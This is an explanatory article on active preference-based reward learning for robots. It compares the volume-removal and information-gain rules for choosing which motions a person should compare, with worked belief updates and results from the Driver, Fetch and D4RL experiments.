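# Volume removal and information gain: choosing which robot motions a person should compare

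## Teaching a robot by comparing its motions

Preference-based reward learning is a way to find out how a person wants a robot to behave. The robot shows the person two or more motions, and the person picks the one they prefer. From a series of these answers, the robot estimates a *reward function*, a formula that scores every possible motion, high for those the person would like and low for the rest. The robot can then search for the motion that scores highest and carry it out. The method is called *active* when the robot chooses its own questions. Two rules for choosing them, volume removal and information gain, can lead to very different questions.

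### Why ask for comparisons

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) starts with the example of a household robot that clears plates from a kitchen table. People differ on how far its arm should stay from obstacles and how fast it should move, so an engineer cannot make these choices for everyone at the factory. Writing a reward function by hand is hard even when it only has to match one person's preferences.

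Instead of comparing motions, a person can show the robot what to do, and the robot can infer the reward from the demonstration. This approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, works only if people can demonstrate something close to what they want. Bıyık (2022) argues in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that they rarely can. One reason is that a typical robot arm has seven joints, and Sadigh (2017) points out in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* that people cannot coordinate seven joints at once.

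Cars are easier to operate, but the way people drive may not be the way they want to be driven. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. It also cites work by Kwon and colleagues, who found that people in risky situations lean consistently towards caution or towards gambling, even when this serves them badly. A robot that copies such demonstrations will copy this habit too. Demonstrations also cover only the situations that happened to come up, so a car that has learned to merge from a few polite examples may have an accident when it first meets an aggressive driver.

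A person could instead rate each motion, for example by scoring the safety of a manoeuvre from 1 to 10. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) describe this as difficult too. A person rating motions has to apply the same scale to each one, but a person comparing two motions only has to consider those two.

Comparisons are easy to answer, but each answer gives the robot little information, whereas a demonstration shows what the person did at every time step. A question with two options yields at most one *bit*, the amount of information in learning how a fair coin landed. Ten answers can therefore distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate reward functions, and only if every answer is correct and every question splits the remaining candidates evenly. The choice of questions matters so much because a question whose answer the robot could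 already have predicted uses up the person's patience and teaches the robot almost nothing.

### One stretch of road

A single driving scene can illustrate most of the vocabulary. In Driver, a two-dimensional simulator used throughout this research, a car can steer, brake and accelerate near another vehicle.

A *trajectory*, written ξ, is a finite sequence of states and actions. The states describe where the cars are at each moment, and the actions are what the controlled car does. The simulator has no randomness, so the starting state and the actions determine the rest of the trajectory. In the version Bıyık and colleagues used in 2019, the car receives a steering value and an acceleration value five times and holds each pair for ten time steps, so the starting state and ten numbers describe the whole motion.

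The robot does not score those ten numbers directly. It first boils the trajectory down to *features*, written Φ(ξ), which summarise what a person might care about. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, describe Driver's four in plain words: staying in the lane, speed, a straight heading, and avoiding collisions. The 2019 paper gives the exact definitions, each an average over the trajectory:

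- Lane position is exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre. It equals 1 at the centre and drops quickly towards 0.
- Speed is (v − 1)², the squared gap between the car's speed v and a reference speed of 1 in the simulator's units.
- Heading is the cosine of the angle between the car and the road, so a car pointing straight ahead gets 1.
- Closeness to the other car is exp(−7x² − 3y²), where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances between the cars. It nears 1 in a collision and 0 when the other car is far away.

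The *reward* is a weighted sum of the features, R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ). The *reward weights* ω represent how much each feature matters to this person and whether they prefer more or less of it. The features are given in advance, so the robot only has to learn ω. Doubling every weight would leave the ranking of motions unchanged, so researchers limit the length of ω to at most 1.

A *query* Q is a set of K trajectories, usually two, from which the person picks a favourite. Sadigh and her co-authors give both options the same starting state and the same behaviour from the other car. In an invented example, the car holds its speed and passes close to the other car in motion A, while in motion B it slows to half speed and keeps its distance. Two riders, one cautious and one in a hurry, see this same pair.

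| Feature | Motion A | Motion B | A − B | Cautious rider's weight | Hurried rider's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane position | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Speed gap | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Heading | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Closeness | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

The cautious rider prefers B, which scores 0.505 to A's 0.37. The hurried rider prefers A, which scores 0.53 to B's 0.445. The column of differences is the *feature difference* ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B). A rider prefers A exactly when ω · ψ is positive, so the query can provide information about the rider's weights only through ψ. Two entries of ψ are zero because both motions keep to the lane equally well and point equally straight, so no answer to this query could reveal anything about how the rider weighs lane-keeping or heading.

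The method assumes that the designers chose the right features and that a weighted sum is the right way to combine them. Sadigh acknowledges that if a person's true reward has a different structure, or if the designers left out a feature, learning may never converge to what the person wants. In Driver, for example, a rider who mostly minds hard braking has no way to express that preference, because none of the four features measures braking.

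To test a learning method in simulation, researchers simulate a person with known weights, have that person answer the queries, and check how close the learned weights come to the true ones. They measure this by *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which rightly ignores their lengths. Alignment is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

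Two people can have a high alignment and still disagree. The cautious and the hurried rider have an alignment of about 0.82, but they give opposite answers to the query above. Papers also compute alignment in different ways. Bıyık and Sadigh average the robot's belief into a single estimate and take one cosine. The 2019 paper takes the cosine for each of 100 samples from the belief and averages those. If half the samples lay 60 degrees to one side of the truth and half 60 degrees to the other, the first calculation would give a perfect 1 and the second 0.5. The second gives a lower score to a robot that is right on average but still unsure, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

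### The loop

At every point the robot holds a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible weights ω. Before any question it usually treats all weights within the length limit as equally likely. Then it goes round a short loop:

1. Draw a set of sample weights from the current belief, since the distribution soon becomes too complicated to handle exactly.
2. Score candidate queries against those samples and keep the best one.
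3. Show its trajectories to the person and record the answer.
4. Update the belief, raising the probability of weights that make the answer likely and lowering the rest, and return to the first step.

The update lowers probabilities without setting them to zero, because people sometimes pick the motion they like less. How far one answer should move the belief depends on a *choice model*, an assumption about how often people make such mistakes.

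The starting belief can already include some information about what the person wants. In their 2020 article, Bıyık and colleagues first use a few demonstrations to form a rough belief, then use comparisons to make finer distinctions. A demonstration may not reliably show everything a person wants, but it can still rule out many possibilities.

A robot could choose better questions by planning the whole sequence. The best first question may depend on which follow-ups it makes possible, and the best follow-up depends on the answer, so the robot would have to compare branching plans. The number of plans grows rapidly with each question. In their main simulations, Bıyık and his co-authors gave the robot 500,000 candidate queries. Looking one question ahead means scoring each query once. Looking two ahead by brute force means scoring all 500,000 again after either answer to every possible first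 question, which takes 5 × 10¹¹ scorings, and each further question multiplies the work by another million. Shortcuts can only partly solve this problem, because finding the best adaptive sequence is in general *NP-hard*, which puts it in a class of problems with no known efficient exact method.

So the robot is *greedy*. It asks the query that looks best for the next update. It uses each answer to update its belief before choosing again, but it can miss plans in which a weak first query sets up an excellent second one.

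### Two ways to score a question

The method depends on what "best" means in the second step. Suppose the kitchen robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 m/s is equally likely to be the person's favourite.

Under *volume removal*, the robot picks the query whose answer it expects to remove the most probability from its belief. This leads it to offer options that seem equally likely to be chosen. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, it offers a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, which splits the possibilities evenly even though nobody can see the difference.

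Under *information gain*, the robot picks the query whose answer it expects to give the most information about the weights. An answer the person could only guess at gives none. A choice between motions at 3 and 7 m/s would split the range at the same midpoint, and the person could tell the motions apart.

If the person could judge speed perfectly, the two questions would be equally useful, because the answer to either would halve the range and give the robot one full bit of information. They differ only because human eyesight and judgement are imperfect. If the person guesses at random between 4.9 and 5.1, the robot learns nothing, and if it treats the answer as reliable, it may discard the correct half of the range. The 2020 article sets the same example on a motorway, where a car asks whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph. Both examples are hypothetical, but the 2019 paper also shows pairs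 of almost equally good options that volume removal produced in simulation.

### How the two rules arrived

Earlier active methods usually searched for queries in a discrete or pre-sampled set. Sadigh and her co-authors suspected that this would not work well for continuous motions such as driving, because there are infinitely many to choose from. In their 2017 paper, the robot constructed driving queries from scratch, adjusting the scene and both of the car's action sequences to maximise the volume removed. They reported faster learning than with methods that chose queries passively or from a fixed set.

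In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh found that generating queries one at a time took an average of 79 seconds per query on the Driver task and more than three minutes on another task, while the person waited. They proposed generating queries in batches, still using volume removal as the basis for scoring. Batches shorten the wait but require more queries in total, because the robot no longer learns from each answer before it picks the next query.

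In 2019, *Asking Easy Questions* argued that volume removal can favour questions nobody can answer, and proposed using information gain instead. The 2020 article extended the argument to robots that also learn from demonstrations. Dorsa Sadigh is an author of all these papers, so the critique came from the group that had introduced volume removal for driving queries. This makes it less likely that the critique misrepresents volume removal, but it also means that much of the comparison between the two scoring rules rests on one group's simulators and code.

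Four test tasks carry most of that comparison, and the 2019 paper uses them all:

| Task | What happens | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system (LDS) | An abstract system with a six-number state and a three-number action | In the 2018 version, simply the control inputs themselves |
| Driver | A simulated car shares the road with another vehicle | Lane position, speed, heading, closeness to the other car |
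| Tosser | A simulated robot throws a capsule-shaped object towards baskets | Distance thrown, greatest height, number of flips, closeness to the nearest basket |
| Fetch | A mobile robot with a seven-joint arm reaches for a goal among obstacles | Closeness to the goal, to the table and to the obstacle; average speed |

Driver, Tosser and Fetch have four features each. With so few features, the weights can be learned from a modest number of one-bit answers, but a person might care about far more in a real kitchen or on a real road. Fetch is also a real robot, and the 2019 study asked participants to compare motions on the physical robot as well as in simulation.

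## Modelling the person's answers and the belief over rewards

To learn from an answer, the robot needs a choice model, which gives the probability of each answer for any weights ω. The usual one is the *softmax* model. Faced with a query of K trajectories, a person with weights ω picks trajectory ξₖ with probability

P(q = ξₖ | Q, ω) = exp(ω · Φ(ξₖ)) / [exp(ω · Φ(ξ₁)) + … + exp(ω · Φ(ξ_K))]

The best option is the likeliest pick, but the others keep some chance. With two options, only the difference in reward matters. Let I be +1 if the person picks the first trajectory and −1 if they pick the second. The formula then reduces to the *logistic* form:

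P(I | Q, ω) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I ω · ψ))

If the two motions have equal reward, the person is equally likely to choose either. A reward gap of 1 raises the probability of choosing the better motion to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 4 to 98%. The model therefore assumes that people make mistakes mainly when the rewards are close. It does not fit someone who presses the wrong button one time in twenty however obvious the answer, and this mismatch can mislead the robot.

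The robot combines the choice model with its belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in ω ∝ P(answer | Q, ω) × old belief in ω

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot multiplies and then rescales the result to total 1. The rule assumes that answers are independent once ω is fixed, so it doesn't account for a person who tires, changes their mind or is influenced by earlier questions. Under this assumption, the belief after ten answers is the starting belief multiplied by ten factors and rescaled, and the order of the answers doesn't matter.

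### One update by hand

Suppose a kitchen arm's motions are described by only two features, closeness to the goal and closeness to an obstacle. Motion A scores 2 higher than motion B on the first and 1 higher on the second, so ψ = (2, 1). The robot assigns equal probability to four candidate weight vectors. The person picks A.

| Candidate ω | ω · ψ | Probability of picking A | Belief before | Belief after |
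|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| (0.4, −0.8) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| (0.2, −0.9) | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Each value in the last column is 0.25 times the probability of picking A, divided by 0.55, the sum of those products. The fourth candidate assigns B a higher reward than A, so its probability falls by about a third, but not to zero.

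A real robot holds a belief over every point of a disc rather than four points. The line ω · ψ = 0 runs through the disc's centre at right angles to ψ and separates the people who prefer A from those who prefer B. If the belief starts uniform, the answer leaves its density unchanged on this line, raises it on A's side and lowers it on B's. The change grows with distance from the line. At the edge of the disc, the density is 1.81 times its old value in the direction of ψ and 0.19 times in the opposite direction. With three features the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. Each new query has its own ψ and shifts belief across a different boundary, so belief gradually concentrates in the region that agrees with most of the answers.

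If the robot repeated the query and the person now picked B, the product of the two factors would be largest on the line. Contradictory answers are therefore evidence that the person finds the motions about equally good.

### How much noise the model assumes

The length limit on ω, which Bıyık and Sadigh also use, confines it to the *unit ball*. The length of ω doesn't affect which motion a person prefers, but in the softmax model it affects how reliably they choose that motion. Doubling the weights doubles every reward gap, so the person picks the better motion more often. Without a limit, a run of perfectly consistent answers would favour ever longer vectors, and the starting belief could not be spread evenly over an infinite space.

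The limit also caps how decisive anyone can be. Within the unit ball, ω · ψ cannot exceed the length of ψ. In the driving query from the first section, ψ has length 0.39, so no ω in the ball gives either motion a probability above 60%. The cautious rider, whose reward for motion B is higher by 0.135, picks it only 53% of the time. If an engineer multiplied every feature by 10, the same rider with the same weights would pick B 79% of the time. The units of the features therefore also set how noisy the robot expects people's answers to be.

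The designer makes this setting explicit with a *rationality coefficient* β, which multiplies each reward R in the softmax formula. At β = 0 the person guesses, and when β is large they pick the better motion almost every time. Setting β to 10 has the same effect as multiplying the features by 10. Comparisons alone cannot separate β from the length of ω, because only their product affects the answers.

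A separate β is still useful because it lets a designer match the noise to real people without changing the features. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that learning β can also make features easier to design. β can also differ between kinds of feedback. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) uses one coefficient for how well people demonstrate a motion and another for how well they choose between motions.

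### Allowing "About Equal"

A *strict* query forces the person to choose even when they see no difference. A *weak preference query* also accepts the answer "About Equal". To model it, Bıyık and colleagues build on a 1977 model by Krishnan and add a *minimum perceivable difference*, δ, which is zero or more. If x = ω · ψ is the first motion's lead in reward, the three probabilities are

- P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − x))
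- P(second) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + x))
- P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second)

The three probabilities sum to one. Let a = exp(δ − x) and b = exp(δ + x), so that ab = exp(2δ). The probabilities then have the common denominator (1 + a)(1 + b) and the numerators 1 + b, 1 + a and ab − 1. The numerators add up to 1 + a + b + ab, which equals the denominator.

Bıyık and colleagues set δ to 1 in their experiments, which gives these values:

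| First motion's lead | Picks first | Picks second | "About Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

δ can be read as the reward gap at which the person picks the better motion half the time. Despite its name, it is not a sharp threshold, since this person still picks one of two identical motions 54% of the time. When δ is 0, the chance of "About Equal" is zero and the model reduces to the strict model.

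An "About Equal" answer is most probable where ω · ψ = 0, so it concentrates the belief around that plane instead of shifting it to one side. In simulations with 100 reward functions, Bıyık and colleagues compared a robot that used these answers with one that discarded them. Using them improved learning in Driver, Tosser and Fetch but made very little difference in the linear system. Part of the benefit of weak queries therefore comes from the information in the extra answer, in addition to the wrong answers it prevents.

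People differ in how small a difference they can see, so δ may be unknown. The robot can then hold a joint belief over ω and δ. Each sample is a pair (ω, δ), and each answer raises the probability of the pairs that make that answer likely. If someone often answers "About Equal" when the robot's model predicts that they can tell the motions apart, the belief shifts towards a larger δ.

Choosing queries becomes harder, because the goal is to learn ω, and δ matters only as a means to that. Scoring a query by what it reveals about ω alone requires a fresh set of ω samples for every sampled δ. Counting information about either one takes less computation, but some questions then go toward learning δ. Bıyık and colleagues tested this simpler score on 100 simulated users whose true δ was between 0 and 2. Knowing δ gave the best results, but weak queries with an unknown δ still beat strict ones. The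 simulated users answered according to the same model that the robot was fitting, so the test shows that δ can be learned when the model is right, but not whether the model describes people.

### Drawing samples from the belief

After a few answers the belief is a product of several logistic curves, cut off at the edge of the ball. No simple formula gives its total, which the robot would need in order to turn it into proper probabilities. The *Metropolis* algorithm gets around this by walking through the ball:

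1. Start at any ω in the ball.
2. Propose a nearby point by adding a small random step.
3. Divide the unscaled belief at the new point by the unscaled belief at the current one. Points outside the ball count as zero.
4. If the ratio is at least 1, move. If it is smaller, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay and count the current point again.

The unknown total cancels in the division. In the kitchen example, if the walk is at the first candidate and the proposed move is to the fourth, it moves there with probability 0.38 / 0.73, or about 52%. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its probability under the belief, so the points along it can serve as samples. Bıyık and Sadigh use an adaptive version, which adjusts the size and direction of its steps based on the samples drawn so far, and keep 1,000 samples.

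Each step needs the probability of every answer so far. To speed this up, Bıyık and Sadigh, like Palan and colleagues, replace the logistic curve with min(1, exp(I ω · ψ)). This factor is 1 if ω agrees with the answer, and otherwise shrinks exponentially with the size of the disagreement. The logarithm of the whole belief is therefore minus the sum of the disagreements, apart from a constant.

The shortcut stays close to the logistic curve for strong disagreements. At a gap of 2 on the wrong side, the shortcut gives 0.135 and the logistic curve gives 0.119. On the agreeing side it discards information, so in the kitchen example it would give the first three candidates the same belief, about 0.28 each, although the first fits the answer much better than the third. The shortcut is also not a true probability, because it gives both answers a value of 1 when the motions are equally good. This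 distorts query scores if the robot also uses the shortcut to compute them.

Both curves are *log-concave*, meaning their logarithms never bend upwards. Multiplying log-concave functions gives another log-concave function, so the belief has a single peak or a single flat top, however many answers the robot collects. This makes sampling much safer, because a walk that takes small steps cannot get stuck on a lower peak and miss a higher one. The logistic curve already has this property, so the shortcut's benefit is speed. "About Equal" answers also preserve the single peak. Learning β together with ω can produce more than one peak, because the two are multiplied together.

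### Starting from a demonstration

Palan and colleagues introduced *DemPref*, the method from the first section that starts from demonstrations and refines the belief with comparisons. It treats a demonstration ξᴰ as a noisy attempt at the best motion, with probability proportional to exp(βᴰ ω · Φ(ξᴰ)), where βᴰ is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. The starting belief is then

b⁰(ω) ∝ exp(βᴰ ω · [Φ(ξ₁ᴰ) + … + Φ(ξ_Lᴰ)])

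inside the unit ball and zero outside it. Demonstrations tilt the belief towards their own summed features, whereas a comparison tilts it towards a difference between features.

This formula is a simplification. An exact version would also divide by the total of exp(βᴰ ω · Φ(ξ)) over every trajectory the person could have shown, because that total depends on ω. In Driver, as defined in the first section, a demonstration that keeps well clear of the other car has a closeness feature near 0, so it barely changes the belief about the closeness weight, even though keeping clear is good evidence that the person dislikes closeness. The formula also raises the heading weight after almost any sensible drive, because the heading feature is near 1 for almost all of them. A small βᴰ limits these errors, and Bıyık and colleagues used 0.02 by default.

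Even this rough starting point saved many queries in simulation. Palan and colleagues tested Driver, a version of Fetch with three features, and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. For each task, they chose one set of true weights by hand, generated demonstrations by optimising the true reward, and ran every condition eight times with volume-removal queries. They then counted how many queries a robot without demonstrations needed to reach the same alignment as a robot with one demonstration and 10 queries.

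| Task | Queries needed without a demonstration | Effect of three demonstrations instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 30 | Better, but only during the first 10 queries |
| Lunar Lander | 35 | Better |
| Fetch | 20 | Worse than one, though still better than none |

The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, because the paper describes runs of 25 queries, which is inconsistent with matches at 30 and 35, and because each task had only one true reward. But the gap is wide enough in all three tasks that the direction of the result is probably right.

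Palan and colleagues attribute the Fetch result to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for a robot arm. The formula adds up the demonstrations' features, so three similar ones affect the belief like a single one with three times the βᴰ. If they are poor, the belief becomes more confident in the wrong rewards, and later answers have to correct it. Palan and colleagues recommend using a single demonstration.

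In a variant of DemPref called *iterated correction*, the robot shows two new motions beside the demonstration, and the person ranks all three. The favourite replaces the demonstration in the next query, so every query contains at least one reasonable option. The robot models a ranking by applying the softmax formula repeatedly, first to the top choice among all the options and then to the next choice among those left. A ranking of three motions has six possible outcomes and can carry up to 2.6 bits, compared with 1.6 for naming only the favourite. In simulation, the robot learned as much from rankings of three options as from choices of the best of five.

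Iterated correction helped most when the demonstration was poor. Palan and colleagues generated 100 demonstrations and started the robot from either the best or the worst. With the worst demonstration, the ordinary method needed far more than 25 queries in Driver and about 20 in Lunar Lander to match 10 queries with iterated correction. With the best, it needed about 20 in Driver and about 15 in Lunar Lander, and the Lunar Lander difference was not statistically significant.

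A demonstration could also come after the comparisons. Bayes' rule would give the same belief from the same evidence in either order, but a robot that has already seen the demonstration can choose better questions. Bıyık and colleagues tested the two orders with 15 weak queries and 100 random reward functions in each of four tasks. Alignment was consistently but only slightly higher with the demonstration first, so most of DemPref's gain comes from having a demonstration at all.

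### When the reward is not a weighted sum

This model assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of given features. Suppose a robot plays mini-golf with several targets, and a person values each target differently. Speed and angle determine where the ball goes, but no weighted sum of the two can express a preference for the second and fifth targets. A linear reward would need extra features, such as the distance to each target.

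One solution is to learn the features. A neural network usually ends in a layer that computes a weighted sum, so its earlier layers can serve as Φ and its final weights as ω. An engineer can train the whole network and then sample only the final weights, much as before. This gives the robot a belief over those weights but no measure of uncertainty about the learned features.

The reward can also be modelled without a weighted sum, using a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the rewards of any finite set of motions follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) apply one to the mini-golf task in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, with speed and angle as the only features. Their *kernel*, the function that sets how strongly two rewards are correlated, is based on exp(−θ × squared distance between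 the features). Similar shots therefore have similar rewards, and a larger θ lets the reward change more abruptly. Adding a constant to every reward would not change any of the answers, so they fix the reward at zero for one arbitrary point.

The choice model is *probit*, which adds Gaussian noise to the reward gap and gives an S-shaped curve much like the logistic. After an answer, the belief is no longer exactly Gaussian. A *Laplace approximation* restores the Gaussian form by finding the most probable reward values and fitting a Gaussian whose spread matches the curvature at that peak. A more accurate alternative exists but is slower.

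This flexibility requires more computation. With N answered queries, the robot has to handle a matrix with 2N rows and columns, and the method assumes a small number of features. Scoring new queries is also harder, because the robot has to draw new reward values from the Gaussian process for each trajectory it considers. With a linear reward, it can sample ω once and then compute the reward of any motion.

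### Beliefs over neural networks

Neural networks can take in many more inputs, but a belief over their weights is hard to store or sample. The reward networks in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) have two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. A Gaussian belief over just these weights needs a covariance matrix of almost 17 million entries. The reward is also no longer linear in the weights, so the belief is not guaranteed to be log-concave and may have many peaks, which makes it harder to sample.

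The *PreferenceEKF* method restricts the belief to a small part of the weight space. It first trains the network on eight answered queries, records how the weights move during training, and extracts 200 main directions of movement. The full weights θ depend on 200 numbers z through θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is the trained network's weights and A holds the directions. The belief over z is a Gaussian whose covariance matrix has only 40,000 entries.

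An *extended Kalman filter*, a standard tool for tracking a hidden state from noisy measurements, updates this belief after each answer. It approximates the logistic curve by a straight line at the current estimate, compares the predicted answer with the real one, and shifts the estimate in proportion to the error. It needs only the newest answer, while the other methods in the study retrain on all of them. With the straight-line approximation, an answer that contradicts a confident prediction moves the belief very little, because the logistic curve is steepest where the two answers are about equally likely and almost flat where the network is confident. Exact Bayesian updating would treat the same answer as strong evidence.

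Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded simulated behaviour that includes walking robots, a hand twirling a pen and maze navigation. For each robot, every method in the comparison used information gain to choose 60 queries from a pool of 150,000. A simulated person answered them, giving the wrong answer to roughly 5–15%. The score measured how much probability the learned reward gave to the answers on 3,000 test queries, averaged over the course of learning.

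| Rival method | How it represents uncertainty | PreferenceEKF's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Five separately trained networks | 0.05 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout | One network with random parts switched off | 0.25 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace | A Gaussian around one trained network | 0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Last-layer sampling | Samples of the final weights only | 0.01 | 0.064 |

PreferenceEKF scored about as well as last-layer sampling and better than the rest. Its main advantage over last-layer sampling was speed, as an active run took 12 minutes rather than 780. Despite the differences in score, when Zhou and Biyik trained simulated robots on the learned rewards, all the active methods led to similar performance, at or slightly below that from training on the true reward.

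For a robot that chooses its own questions, the more important comparison is between chosen and random questions. Deep ensembles learned clearly faster from chosen queries than from random ones, by 0.12 on the same score. For PreferenceEKF the difference was 0.01, with a p-value of 0.077, so Zhou and Biyik conclude that its active version did not outperform the random one. Its strong results seem to come mainly from how it represents the belief rather than from which questions it asks.

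The tests on human answers were even less encouraging. Using preference labels that another group had collected from crowd workers, Zhou and Biyik found that every method predicted the answers poorly and none learned better from chosen queries than from random ones. They suspect that the labels mix people with conflicting preferences, which a Gaussian belief cannot represent because it has only one peak.

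## Volume removal and the unanswerable questions it can favour

Once the robot has a belief over the weights ω, it can calculate how each possible answer to a query would change that belief. Sadigh and colleagues treat learning as removing parts of the space of possible weights, so a good query removes a lot. Volume removal scores a query by how much probability an answer would remove before the robot rescales the belief to total 1. Most of the rule's problems come from measuring the removal before rescaling.

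### How much an answer removes

*Volume* is the total mass of the unnormalised belief. Before a question, the mass is 1. When the person answers, the robot multiplies the belief at every ω by P(answer | Q, ω). These factors are at most 1, so the mass cannot grow. The remaining mass is the average of P(answer | Q, ω) over the belief, written p̄, so the answer removes 1 − p̄.

The same p̄ is also the probability the robot gave to that answer before hearing it, so an answer removes a lot of volume when the robot gave it a low probability. In the earlier kitchen update, the robot rescaled its belief by dividing by 0.55, which was p̄ for motion A. The answer "A" therefore removed 0.45 of the volume, and "B" would have removed 0.55.

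The robot has to choose a query before it knows the answer, so it needs one score that covers every possible answer. Bıyık and Sadigh use the worst case. Their robot looks for the query that achieves

max min{ E[1 − p(I | ω)], E[1 − p(−I | ω)] }

where E averages over the belief, I is one answer and −I is the other. The inner minimum is the volume that the less productive answer would remove, which is 0.45 for the kitchen query. The outer maximum runs over all the pairs of motions the robot could show.

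Later papers use the expected volume instead. In their 2020 article, Bıyık and colleagues subtract the unnormalised new belief from the old one, add up the difference over all ω, and average over the answers. Answer q arrives with probability p̄_q and removes 1 − p̄_q, so the score is

Σ p̄_q (1 − p̄_q) = 1 − Σ p̄_q²

because the forecasts add up to 1. The kitchen query scores 0.495, just short of the highest possible score for two options, 0.5. A real robot estimates each p̄ by averaging over its sample weights.

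With two options, the two objectives always rank queries in the same order. If m is the smaller of the two forecasts, the worst-case score is m and the expected score is 2m(1 − m), and both rise as m approaches ½. With three options, the two orders can differ. A query with forecasts of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 scores 0.5 on both objectives, while one with forecasts of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 scores 0.45 in the worst case but 0.596 in expectation.

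Both scores depend only on the averages p̄, so two queries with the same averages get the same score, even if one separates the candidate weights sharply and the other not at all.

### Three queries and four candidates

Suppose the robot has four equally likely candidates for the weights ω and can ask one of three queries. Each entry is the probability that a person with those weights picks the first option. The numbers are made up for illustration.

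| Query | ω₁ | ω₂ | ω₃ | ω₄ | Average p̄ | Expected volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.725 | 0.399 |

Under all four candidates, the person is equally likely to pick either option in Query A, so either answer leaves each candidate with a probability of 0.25. Query B is easy to answer and splits the candidates in half. If the person picks the first option, the probabilities of ω₁ and ω₂ rise to 0.475 each, and those of the other two fall to 0.025 each.

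Query C is just as easy to answer but splits the candidates three to one. The probability of ω₄ falls from 0.25 to 0.02 if the person picks the first option and rises to 0.86 if they pick the second. The robot learns something about ω₄ either way, yet C scores below A, from which it can learn nothing.

Bıyık and colleagues compared A and B in 2019 and pointed out that volume removal rates the two queries equally, even though A is hard for the person and useless to the robot. C makes the problem worse, because volume removal now rates the useless query highest.

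The scores go wrong because they are computed without rescaling the belief. An answer to A halves every candidate's mass, so the robot counts half the volume as removed. But since every candidate shrinks by the same factor, rescaling the belief returns each one to its old probability.

The kitchen robot's two questions about reaching speed, 4.9 or 5.1 m/s and 3 or 7 m/s, tie at 0.5 in the same way. The rule doesn't favour the first question, whose two speeds nobody can tell apart, but it gives the robot no reason to avoid it.

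### Identical motions get the highest score

A *trivial query* shows the same trajectory K times and asks the person to choose. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that no query can remove more expected volume than this one.

The proof needs only the fact that the K forecasts add up to 1. Squares cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ Σ (p̄_k − 1/K)² = Σ p̄_k² − 2/K + 1/K = Σ p̄_k² − 1/K

Therefore Σ p̄_k² is at least 1/K, and the score is at most 1 − 1/K. If all K motions are identical, the softmax model assigns each a probability of 1/K for every ω, so the forecasts are also 1/K and the score reaches this maximum.

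The 2019 paper calls the trivial query "the" global solution. The 2020 article correctly calls it "a" global solution, because any query whose forecasts are all equal, including query B, reaches the same limit.

The limit rises with the number of options K, from 0.5 for two to 0.667 for three and 0.8 for five. A robot that could choose K could therefore raise its score by showing five copies of a motion instead of two.

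A robot that found the trivial query could also get stuck on it. The answer leaves the belief unchanged, so if the trivial query had the best score before, it still does. The limit doesn't fall as the robot learns. Even if the robot knew ω exactly, two identical motions would still score 0.5, so a high score doesn't mean there is anything left to learn.

### Separating disagreement from noise

The score 1 − Σ p̄² is the probability that two people drawn at random from the robot's belief, each asked the query once, would give different answers.

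They can differ for two reasons. They may want different things, which is what the robot hopes to find out, or one of them may have picked the motion they like less. For a two-option query, let P be the probability that a person with weights ω picks the first option. P varies with ω, and its average is p̄. Since the average of P² is Var(P) + p̄²,

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[P] − E[P²] + Var(P) = E[P(1 − P)] + Var(P)

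Doubling both sides gives

score = 2Var(P) + 2E[P(1 − P)]

The variance term measures how much the candidates differ in the answer they predict. The other term measures the noise in the person's own answers, as the probability that one person, asked the same question twice, gives two different answers.

| Query | Disagreement, 2Var(P) | Noise, 2E[P(1 − P)] | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
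| B | 0.405 | 0.095 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.304 | 0.095 | 0.399 |

All of A's score is noise. Volume removal adds the two terms, so a query with less disagreement can score just as high if it is harder to answer.

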